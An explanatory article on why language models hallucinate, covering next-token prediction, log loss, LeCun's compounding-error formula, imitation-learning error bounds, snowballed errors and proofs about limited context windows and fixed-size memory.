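# Why language models hallucinate: what is proved about next-token prediction and limited context

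## How a language model generates text, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which engineers train on enormous collections of writing. These models sometimes produce statements that are false, contradict material the user supplied, or contradict their own earlier output. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, a term borrowed loosely from psychology that does not imply the model perceives anything.

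In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate, and some claim to have proved that models can never stop doing so. In several of their arguments, the cause is that a model produces its text one small piece at a time.

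### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most models get their vocabulary of tokens from byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure merges it into a new symbol, d, and the string becomes "dcddc". Merging "dc" into e then gives "ede". The two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three but add two symbols to the alphabet. On a large body of English, the same procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several.

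A language model takes the tokens so far and outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the reply, "capital" 0.8 after "The", "is" 0.9 after "The capital", and then "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. "The capital is Canberra" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the version with Sydney has 0.144. Such a model is called autoregressive because each choice depends on the earlier ones. In ordinary generation, the software never goes back to change a token.

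The software's method for picking a token is separate from the model. It can sample, drawing at random according to the probabilities, in which case four in ten of the replies that reach "The capital is" will continue with "Sydney". It can also take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, and always output "Canberra". A setting called temperature moves between the two. At a temperature of one half, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to about 0.69. Baptista and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can miss the most probable text as a whole, because a slightly less probable token now may lead to a much more probable continuation.

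A model's context window is the maximum number of recent tokens it can use to choose the next one. Tokens outside the window have no direct effect on that choice. One version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, had a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages, and later Llama models reached about 128,000. Longer windows take more computation because the transformer, the standard architecture, compares every token in the window with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

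### Log loss and KL divergence

The probabilities come from training. At each position in a real text, the training program computes a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.51 for a probability of 0.6, and 0 for a probability of 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the average log loss.

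Even a perfect model pays some log loss, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that in real writing "The capital is" continues with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" once in ten, since plenty of people get this wrong. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would pay 0.325 on average. The model above, with its 0.6 and 0.4, pays 0.551. The excess, 0.226, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the model from the true distribution. Writing p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the definition is

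KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

which here comes to 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that really occurs approaches zero.

Baptista and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum, over all positions, of the average KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Training on one token at a time therefore fits whole texts as well. But each average is taken over passages of real text, and when the model generates text, it conditions on text it has produced itself.

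Even the perfect model in the example, with a divergence of zero, outputs "Sydney" in one sample out of ten. Log loss measures how closely a model matches what people write, including the false things they write. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further to favour responses people rate highly. That changes the probabilities but not the token-by-token procedure.

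### What the chain rule settles

The multiplication in the Canberra example is an instance of the chain rule of probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁ x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The rule is an identity and contains no approximation. It follows that for any distribution over finite texts, wherever it came from, there are next-token distributions whose product reproduces it exactly. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes, give a short proof.

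A toy language with three possible replies illustrates their construction: "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Yes please" with 0.3, and "No" with 0.2. Replies that begin with "Yes" have a total probability of 0.8, so "Yes" gets 0.8 as the first token. After "Yes", the token "please" gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the end marker gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the token probabilities recovers the original 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 for "Yes please" and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for "Yes". In general, a token's probability is the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix including that token, divided by the total for the prefix before it. When these ratios are multiplied, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the probability of the whole text.

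The converse fails, as Cotterell and colleagues also show. In one of their examples, the letter b can only be followed by another b, so finite texts get only a third of the probability and the rest goes to texts that never end. This problem comes from badly chosen next-token distributions and does not affect the result in the other direction.

A text is globally consistent when it satisfies all its constraints together. Checking statements in pairs can miss a contradiction. For example, any two of the statements "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Clara" and "Clara is older than Anna" are compatible, but all three cannot be true. The theorem applies to a distribution that gives probability only to globally consistent texts, as it does to any other. So there is a next-token generator that never contradicts itself, provided it can condition on all the preceding text. The argument that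 a model must eventually contradict itself because it writes from left to right and cannot revise is therefore invalid without another premise. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point that, computation aside, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

Trained models can still be inconsistent. Baptista and colleagues note that nothing in the method prevents a model from stating that 2 × 2 = 5, though the probability may be low. The standard final step of a transformer gives every token a probability above zero, so tokens that have zero probability in the ideal distribution get, at best, a very small one.

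### Four places where failure can enter

The chain rule shows that the right next-token distributions exist. To use them, a model must meet four conditions, each of which can fail separately: it must have learned the distributions, be able to compute them in reasonable time, have the relevant earlier text in its window, and have been trained on data that contained the facts in question.

Learning can fail because the class of models being trained contains no member that matches the true distribution, which statisticians call misspecification, or because training stops short of the best member. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3, although there is only one. The word was in the prompt, so no fact was missing, but the model received it as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1,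 a related model that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two had similar training data, as the paper assumes, the error came from the DeepSeek-V3 model rather than its data.

A distribution can be well defined and still be too hard to compute. The recipe above divides one total by another, and each total runs over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and ten tokens still to write, there are 10⁴⁰ continuations. Many distributions allow shortcuts, but no shortcut is known for others. For example, a prompt that asks for a message to be decrypted without the key may fully determine a single right answer that no practical computer could find.

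Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, clearly show the effect of a short window because they predicted each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", whose correct completions are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give both the same prediction. If it answers "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it errs with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, an average of one half for any q. Better training cannot lower this average, because "She" and "He" are outside the model's window.

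The remaining case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as Kalai's birthday. A person's name and profession don't predict the day they were born, so a model can't infer the date if its training data never gave it. False dates in the training data also cause errors, because the model learns them.

### What a statement can conflict with

The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, preprint) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source document, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts and which may be true. Once people began asking models questions without providing a source document, the term came to cover fluent falsehoods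 in general.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, while *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses it for content that isn't grounded in the training data. So two papers that report on extrinsic hallucinations can be measuring different things.

Liu and colleagues propose deciding what counts as a hallucination by stating three things in advance: the reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it available to the model, and the policy for conflicts between sources. In their example, a user tells the model that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the prompt defines what is true, but correct if the real world does. A claim to have cut hallucinations by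 40% has no clear meaning until someone specifies which reference world applies.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler division, taken from earlier work, that sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. The output may conflict with the world, as when a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. It may conflict with the prompt, as when a model summarizes an article about a company that missed analysts' expectations and writes that the company exceeded them. (Both examples are from Liu and colleagues.) Or it may conflict with the model's own earlier text, as when a character in a generated story is an only child in the first chapter and has a sister in the fifth. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a generated statement that is false or that contradicts the prompt or the model's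 own earlier text.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a narrower sense. It follows a proposal to reserve the word "hallucination" for responses that do not match the evidence the model was supposed to use, and to treat factual truth as a separate matter that needs an outside authority. The proposal has some merit, because a text can be consistent and still false. Suppose the answer about Murakami continued with "He travelled to Stockholm that December to accept the prize, and sales of his novels rose." The text would be globally consistent, and a reader who had nothing else to check it against could not discover that it was false. A reader can find a contradiction from the text alone, which proves that at least one statement is wrong, though not which one. So a proof that models must contradict themselves would not explain coherent inventions,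 and a proof that they must get some facts wrong would not show that they contradict themselves.

A definition of hallucination must also settle whether "I don't know" counts as one. Li and colleagues formally count any response outside the set of acceptable answers as a hallucination. It matters a great deal whether that set includes "I don't know", because a program that always gives this reply never states a falsehood but is useless. Kalai and colleagues count the reply as valid.

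### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose a model answers a million different questions and gets exactly one wrong. It fails to meet a guarantee that every answer is correct. Whether it meets a guarantee about the average error rate depends on how often people ask each question. The error rate is one in a million if all the questions are equally common, but one half if the question it gets wrong makes up half of what people ask.

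Some proofs of failure concern the worst case, and others concern an average. A worst-case result shows that the model fails on some input or target, but not how often such inputs occur. The formal definition in Li and colleagues is worst-case, since a single bad query is enough for a model to count as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues instead bound an average, the probability that a response is an error when prompts come from a given distribution. KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when predictions after rare prefixes are terrible.

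Another kind of guarantee concerns the limit of endless data. Imagine a program that memorises every question and answer it meets, and guesses otherwise. If there are infinitely many questions and each one eventually turns up, the program eventually answers each one correctly for good, but at every stage it is still guessing on infinitely many. A guarantee in the limit can therefore hold even though a guarantee on every input fails at every stage. The training objective has a similar guarantee in the limit. With a rich enough class of models, endless data and perfect optimisation, minimising log loss recovers the true next-token distributions. We can't infer from this how close a real model gets on finite data.

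### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for hallucination. The first is that errors compound, because each token carries some risk of being wrong and all later tokens depend on it. The second is that the context window has a fixed size and so cannot hold everything that a long consistent text requires. The third is that constraints on the whole text can make the right next token extremely hard to compute, even when the whole prefix fits in the window. The fourth uses computability theory to argue that no computable model can be right on every question. The fifth is that hallucination comes from missing knowledge and from tests that reward guessing. This explanation links error rates to the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and to calibration, which is the agreement between a model's probabilities and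 actual frequencies.

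## The view that errors compound from token to token

A language model generates an answer one token at a time and, in ordinary generation, can't revise earlier tokens. If each token carries some risk of error, longer answers should be wrong more often. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed this argument as a formula and concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed". More than a decade earlier, robotics researchers had proved a related result about machines that learn by imitation: their total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

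### LeCun's formula

LeCun put the argument forward in 2023 for a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and he has repeated it many times since. In the version that LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presented at Harvard, all possible token sequences form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so

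P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e = 0.01, one token is right with probability 0.99, and two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. A model this reliable at each token gets a hundred-token answer right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and a thousand-token answer with probability of about one in 23,000.

In the blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the probability of a correct answer falls to one half at a length of roughly 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. That is about 70 tokens when e is 1% and about 700 when e is 0.1%. Training that cuts the error rate tenfold therefore allows answers only ten times as long at the same reliability. For a 10,000-token document to have a 90% chance of being correct, e would have to be about one in 95,000.

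In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argued that e stays above zero because training can't cover every prompt. Developers can train a model on questions like the ones most people ask, and he guessed that this might cover 80% of them. But the possible prompts vastly outnumber those in any training set, and no amount of fine-tuning can cover the many rare ones. He mentioned cases in which replacing a few words of an English question with their equivalents in another language turned a good answer into nonsense. This is a decent argument that every model fails on some prompts, but a much weaker one for the formula's assumption that every token of every answer carries a risk of error.

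In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported from a talk there that LeCun still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: errors at different tokens are independent, e is the same at every position, and an answer that has gone wrong never recovers.

The 37% figure depends on errors being independent. Imagine a model that answers 99 questions in a hundred without any error and gets every token wrong on the remaining one. Its average error rate per token is still 1%, as before, but because the errors are all in one answer, 99% of its hundred-token answers are correct. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. The Harvard slide did not state the assumption, but his slides of September 2025 state it next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive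 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, a trade-press report.

The argument can do without strict independence, though. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the tree of correct answers, given that all the tokens before it stayed inside. Then the chain rule gives

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

which is exact however the errors depend on each other. If every eₜ is at least e, the product is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, and LeCun's exponential decay follows. So the stronger form of his argument needs only a floor under the risk: however well an answer has gone so far, the next token must still have at least some fixed chance of ruining it. The clustered model above has no such floor, because once it gets its first token right it makes no further errors.

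Whether the risk of error per token has a floor in real models is an empirical question. If the risk at token t were 1/(t + 1)², for instance, it would start at a quarter and shrink so fast that the probability of a correct answer would never fall below one half, however long the answer. The preprint *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, with most of the risk in a small share of key tokens.

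Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If a token takes the text outside the tree of correct answers, no continuation is correct, so recovery is impossible by definition. But suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, that should be 102." If a text with a corrected slip counts as a correct answer, writing 112 didn't take the text outside the tree, and e is smaller than a count of wrong tokens would suggest. If it doesn't count, e is larger, but the formula then measures something most readers don't care about. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise along the way.

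Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's curve with a model in which the text moves between two states, on track and off track. If the text had a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of getting back at each step, it would be on track about 91% of the time in the long run (0.10/0.11). With no chance of getting back, that share would fall to zero.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) still firmly defend the no-recovery assumption in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, a preprint. They argue that small early errors grow exponentially because a model can't roll back a token once the software has appended it. Their measure of error doesn't quite support this. They define a "perturbation" as the gap in log probability between the model's most probable token and the token it sampled, whether or not either is correct. In the earlier example where "Canberra" had probability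 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, sampling "Sydney" is a perturbation of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the two probabilities were swapped, sampling the correct answer, "Canberra", would be the perturbation.

The proposed remedy lets the system erase and rewrite stretches of text where the model's predictions are especially uncertain. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it averaged 44.8% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 41.4% for the best rival training method. The gain is consistent with the idea that early mistakes do harm, but the experiment doesn't measure how the harm grows with length. It also shows that designers can build software that takes tokens back.

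### Writing as a series of decisions

LeCun's formula gives the probability of making no errors, but it doesn't measure how much goes wrong after the first one. Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, provides such a measure. A typical example is a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. At each step, the program observes a state, such as the view of the road, and picks an action, such as turning the wheel. That action changes what it observes next.

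Text generation fits the same description. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old state with that token appended. The experts are the people who wrote the training text, and pretraining teaches the model to predict the tokens they chose. The horizon, T, is the number of tokens generated.

Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and suppose each step costs something between 0 and 1. If the learner stayed in those states, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But it steers itself, so one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. A driver who never leaves the road provides no recordings of how to get back onto it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total cost then satisfies

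cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point is at most Tε, since each of the T steps adds a risk of at most ε. After departing, the learner may incur the maximum loss of 1 at every step, up to T in all. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so 1,000 is already the maximum total cost over 1,000 steps. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a learner that is right 99.9% of the time on the expert's states.

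*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two examples in which the cost does grow quadratically. In the one from Ross and Bagnell, the learner's cost is exactly (1 − εT) × (expert's cost) + T²ε. This happens, for instance, when all of the learner's errors are at the first step. With the numbers above, the learner always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 999 right if it were in the expert's position, so its average error rate is one in a thousand. But the first mistake puts it somewhere it can't return from, so it incurs the full cost at all 1,000 steps.

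The other example, which they credit to Matti Kääriäinen, is about predicting a sequence. A simple version has the learner copy the previous symbol, a 0 or a 1, over and over. Training always shows it the correct previous symbol, and it miscopies with probability ε. When it runs alone, it copies its own last output. After one slip, it faithfully reproduces the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to flip it back. The expected number of wrong symbols is

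T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2,

or about 284 out of 1,000 when ε = 0.001.

The table gives the expected number of bad steps for different consequences of a slip, with ε = 0.001 throughout.

| What follows a slip | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that step is bad | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every step is bad until another slip reverses it (Kääriäinen's example) | 4.7 | 284 |
| Every later step is bad, with the same risk at each step (LeCun's assumptions) | 4.9 | 368 |
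| Every later step is bad, with all the risk at the first step | 10 | 1,000 |

Every row describes a learner with the same error rate on the expert's states, so we can't use that rate alone to determine which row a language model belongs to. The row depends on what the model does after a mistake, which a test on human-written text doesn't measure.

Both papers went through peer review, and the mathematics is not in dispute. However, T²ε is a worst-case bound, and under other assumptions later researchers have derived bounds that don't grow with the horizon. The setting also fits driving better than writing, because it treats any departure from the expert as a potential mistake, while most sentences have many acceptable next words. To apply the result to text, we have to read ε as the chance of producing a token that no careful writer would have used, which is hard to measure.

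### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses the problem of unfamiliar states by training the learner on them. It first trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts, the algorithm records the states it reaches, and the expert says what to do in each one. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In the driving example, when the program drifts towards the ditch, the human supplies the steering correction that would bring it back.

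The guarantee changes in two ways. The error rate ε now refers to the states the learner itself visits, and a new quantity, u, measures how much one wrong action can cost in total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε.

The proof starts with the expert choosing all T steps, then hands them to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the learner's chance of error at that step, so all T handovers add at most uTε to the cost. If the expert can always repair a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. With u = 5, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the earlier bound.

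If a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. ε may also be larger than before, because it is harder to drive well from the edge of a ditch than from the middle of the road. Even so, Ross and colleagues report that the method beat earlier approaches at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

A writer can often repair a false statement by adding "that was wrong" and continuing. Pretraining provides few examples of this because people mostly publish text with the errors already removed. DAgger would require people to write correct continuations for an enormous number of the model's flawed drafts. Later training, in which the model's own responses are rated, does train it on states it reaches itself. But a rating provides less information than a demonstration, because it doesn't show what a good writer would have done at the point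 where the response went wrong.

### Exposure bias

Researchers on language models call the same mismatch exposure bias. It arises from teacher forcing, the practice of always giving the model the real preceding text during training. Arbuzov and colleagues credit the formal statement of the problem to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and others, which proposed replacing some of the real tokens with the model's own predictions as training went on. (Teacher forcing can also fail in another way, by leaving the model unable to learn the right token even on real text.)

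Because log loss is an average, a model can reach a low loss and still predict very badly after a muddled half-sentence that people almost never write. If the model produces such a half-sentence itself, it uses those bad predictions to choose the next token.

The mismatch certainly exists, because it follows from how training works, but its size is less clear. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet contains plenty of careless and mistaken writing, so a model's own errors may not be very different from the text it was trained on.

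### Snowballing

A language model comes close to the first-step example when it opens a reply with the wrong "Yes" or "No" and then justifies it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tried to provoke this in OpenAI's early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions in three sets of 500. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. The second asked whether a US senator from a given state had ever attended a given college, and none had. The third listed flights between cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another, which was never possible.

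These questions are hard to answer in a single step. Checking that a number is prime, for example, takes many divisions. Yet both models answered yes or no immediately more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

The design meant that a wrong answer had no true justification. A prime number has no factors to cite, and a nonexistent senator has no name. The models cited them anyway. Asked whether 9,677 was prime, GPT-4 replied that it was not, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.)

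The researchers then asked the models about each false claim in a new conversation. GPT-4, for example, correctly replied that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In most cases, then, the models had the knowledge to reject the claim but made it anyway, apparently because it fitted the answer they had already given.

This is the best direct evidence for the view that one error leads to others. I would not be surprised by a high error rate on questions designed to trip a model up, so the 60% and 83% don't show how often models err in ordinary use. The 67% and 87% are more informative.

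The effect also depended on whether the models gave their verdict before or after their reasoning. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the models reasoned first and made far fewer errors, although an error in the reasoning could still lead to others. Both models are now old, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before they answer.

Errors can also snowball without the answer drifting into nonsense. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and then listed factors, which were false because they were consistent with that first claim.

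### Self-delusion

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the Foundations*, a DeepMind preprint, that a model trained only to predict text wrongly treats its own outputs as evidence about the world. This would explain why a model that makes a mistake goes on to treat it as true.

Suppose that biographers know their subject's date of birth and state it correctly 99% of the time. A model trained on biographies will correctly learn that when the text gives 3 July as the date, the person was almost certainly born on 3 July. Now suppose the model writes a biography of someone whose birthday it has never encountered. All 365 dates are about equally likely, so it samples one, which happens to be 3 July. On the next step, the text in its window includes "born on 3 July". If the model treats these words as it would treat a biographer's, its probability for that date jumps from 1/365,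 or about 0.3%, to 99%, even though it has learned nothing new about the person. It may then mention a summer birth or the star sign Cancer with no sign of doubt.

The mistake lies in how the model updates. When someone else wrote the date, Bayes' rule applies:

P(true date | stated date) ∝ P(true date) × P(stated date | true date).

When the model picked the date itself, without knowing the true one, the choice carries no information, and the probabilities should stay where they were:

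P(true date | do(stated date)) = P(true date).

In the study of causation, "do" is standard notation for an action someone takes, as opposed to a fact someone observes. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should condition on what it observes, such as a user's reply, but treat its own outputs as actions.

LeCun's argument and the quadratic bound both assume imperfect learning, in which the model gets a token wrong with probability e or ε. Self-delusion can occur without imperfect learning. Even if the model in the example predicts biographies as well as its training data allow, it still treats its own guess as certain, because the biographers it learned from were not guessing.

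Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach the difference, but the model has to make its own choices and then learn what an expert would have done from the same position. In the example, a biographer who didn't know the birthday and saw a made-up date in the draft would not go on to discuss the star sign. DAgger collects corrections of this kind. Ordinary pretraining text contains very few of them, because the people who wrote it mostly knew what they were writing about.

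## The view that a fixed window cannot hold what consistency requires

A model that never makes a copying mistake can still contradict itself if the text it needs to copy has left its context window. Suppose a story opens by naming its hero, who is equally likely to have any of 1,000 names. The next 10,000 tokens have nothing to do with the hero, and then the name has to appear again. A model with a 1,000-token window no longer has access to the opening by that point. The best it can do is give each name a probability of 0.001, so it contradicts the opening 99.9% of the time.

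This barely affects the model's average log loss. A model with a longer window would have zero loss on the second mention of the name, while this one has a loss of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. (Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one bit is 0.69 on the natural-log scale.) Averaged over the whole story, the excess is about 0.001 bits per token. A model that always got the name right but had a loss 0.002 bits per token higher on the filler would have the higher loss overall.

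### What a short window costs on average

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, a paper that later went through peer review, proved a general version of this. Their theorem uses the mutual information between past and future, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing the text so far reduces uncertainty about the text to come. Between the two mentions of the hero, the only thing that past and future share is the name, so I is about 10 bits. The theorem concerns the best possible predictor that uses only the last ℓ tokens. Compared with the best predictor that uses the entire past, its average excess loss is at most

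I/ℓ.

For the story, the bound is 10/1,000 = 0.01 bits per token. The actual excess is a tenth of that because the name recurs only once in 10,000 tokens. If the story repeated the name after every 1,000 tokens of filler, just outside the window each time, the excess would be 0.00996, almost exactly the bound. Sharan and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

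The proof divides the text into blocks of ℓ tokens. On average, the text before a block shares I bits of information with the text from the start of the block onwards. The chain rule for mutual information splits these bits among the tokens that follow, with some for the first token of the block, some for the second given the first, and so on. The excess loss at a token is the number of bits that the text outside the window would have added to the prediction. For every token in the block, the window reaches back at least to the start of the block, so this loss is no larger than the token's share of the I bits. The losses in a block therefore add up to at most I on average, or at most I/ℓ per token.

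A lack of earlier text can't make a short-window predictor predict badly for long. Whenever it does, the token that actually comes next carries information about the missing text, and that token is now in the window. For example, after the story repeats the hero's name, the name stays in the window for another 1,000 tokens.

A short window can be enough even for a pattern that takes a very long time to repeat. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a source that outputs the same long string of 0s and 1s over and over. If the string is random and has a million symbols, the 40 most recent symbols almost always occur at only one place in it. A predictor that has learned the string can use those 40 symbols to find its position and predict the next symbol.

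The theorem favors short windows, but Sharan and colleagues also call it "a kind of negative result" about average loss as a measure. If a predictor that uses only recent tokens scores almost as well as one with perfect memory, average loss doesn't show which of them keeps a long text consistent. They mention *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film scripted by an early neural network, in which most sentences make sense but there is no overall plot. Consistency can depend on a handful of tokens among thousands, and an average gives those tokens no extra weight. Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring models only at chosen points, much as a question-answering test does.

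In real text, I varies with the length of the passage. In the preprint *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information the two halves of a passage share, using Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in for the true distribution of English. In Wikipedia and in books from before 1919, the shared information grew as a power of the passage's length, L^β, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of β ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95.

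The block proof still holds here, because it depends only on how much information the past shares with the next ℓ tokens. If that amount grows like ℓ^β, the bound on the average loss falls like ℓ^β/ℓ. With β = 0.5, a window four times as long halves the bound instead of quartering it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs a memory that grows at least as fast as L^β to handle long texts well.

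### How much a fixed memory can hold

Some newer architectures, such as Mamba, have a fixed-size memory called a state. They process text one token at a time, updating the state and predicting the next token from it. In a single-author preprint, *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Zhou (2026) derives a limit on what any such state can hold.

Suppose a text lists n unrelated facts, each pairing a key with a value, such as a person's name with a code word. Each value is a random token from a vocabulary of V tokens. After reading the text, the model receives one of the keys and must return its value with an error probability of at most ε.

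A random value takes log₂ V bits to specify. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, tells us how many of those bits the model's answer must supply. Imagine that someone has the answer and wants to know the true value. They need at most one bit to learn whether the answer is right. In the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, they need at most another log₂ V bits to learn the true value. On average, then, the answer leaves at most 1 + ε log₂ V bits missing, so it must supply at least

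(1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits.

The key alone carries no information about its value, so these bits must come from the state. Because the values are independent, information about one is no help with another, and the requirements add up. A state of q bits holds at most q bits of information, which gives

n ≤ q / [(1 − ε) log₂ V − 1].

Take a state of 10⁶ bits, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an error rate of 10%. Then log₂ V is 15.6, each value needs about 13 bits, and the model can recall at most about 77,000 pairs, however long the text is. If it could get half its answers wrong, the limit would still be only about 147,000. (In Zhou's version, each key is a different single token, so a vocabulary of 50,000 couldn't provide that many keys. Two-token keys, such as a first name and a surname, solve this without changing the calculation.)

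This limit doesn't apply to a transformer with full attention inside its window, because its memory grows with the text. For each token, it stores two vectors per layer in the attention cache. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, the cache grows by about 4.2 million bits per token, while specifying the token itself takes only 15.6 bits. The cache therefore can't run out of room for new facts, though the model still has to learn to retrieve them.

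This advantage ends when the text becomes longer than the window. If the next token depends only on the last 128,000 tokens, anything the model computes from them can contain at most the information they hold, about 2 million bits. Zhou therefore classifies a fixed sliding window as fixed-size memory.

The triangle in Zhou's title refers to three properties: constant computation per token, fixed-size memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. A system can have any two of these, but not all three. Mamba's recall does not grow in proportion to the text, and a full attention cache does not have a fixed size. A system that keeps a short summary but rereads the whole text for every question does not keep computation per token constant.

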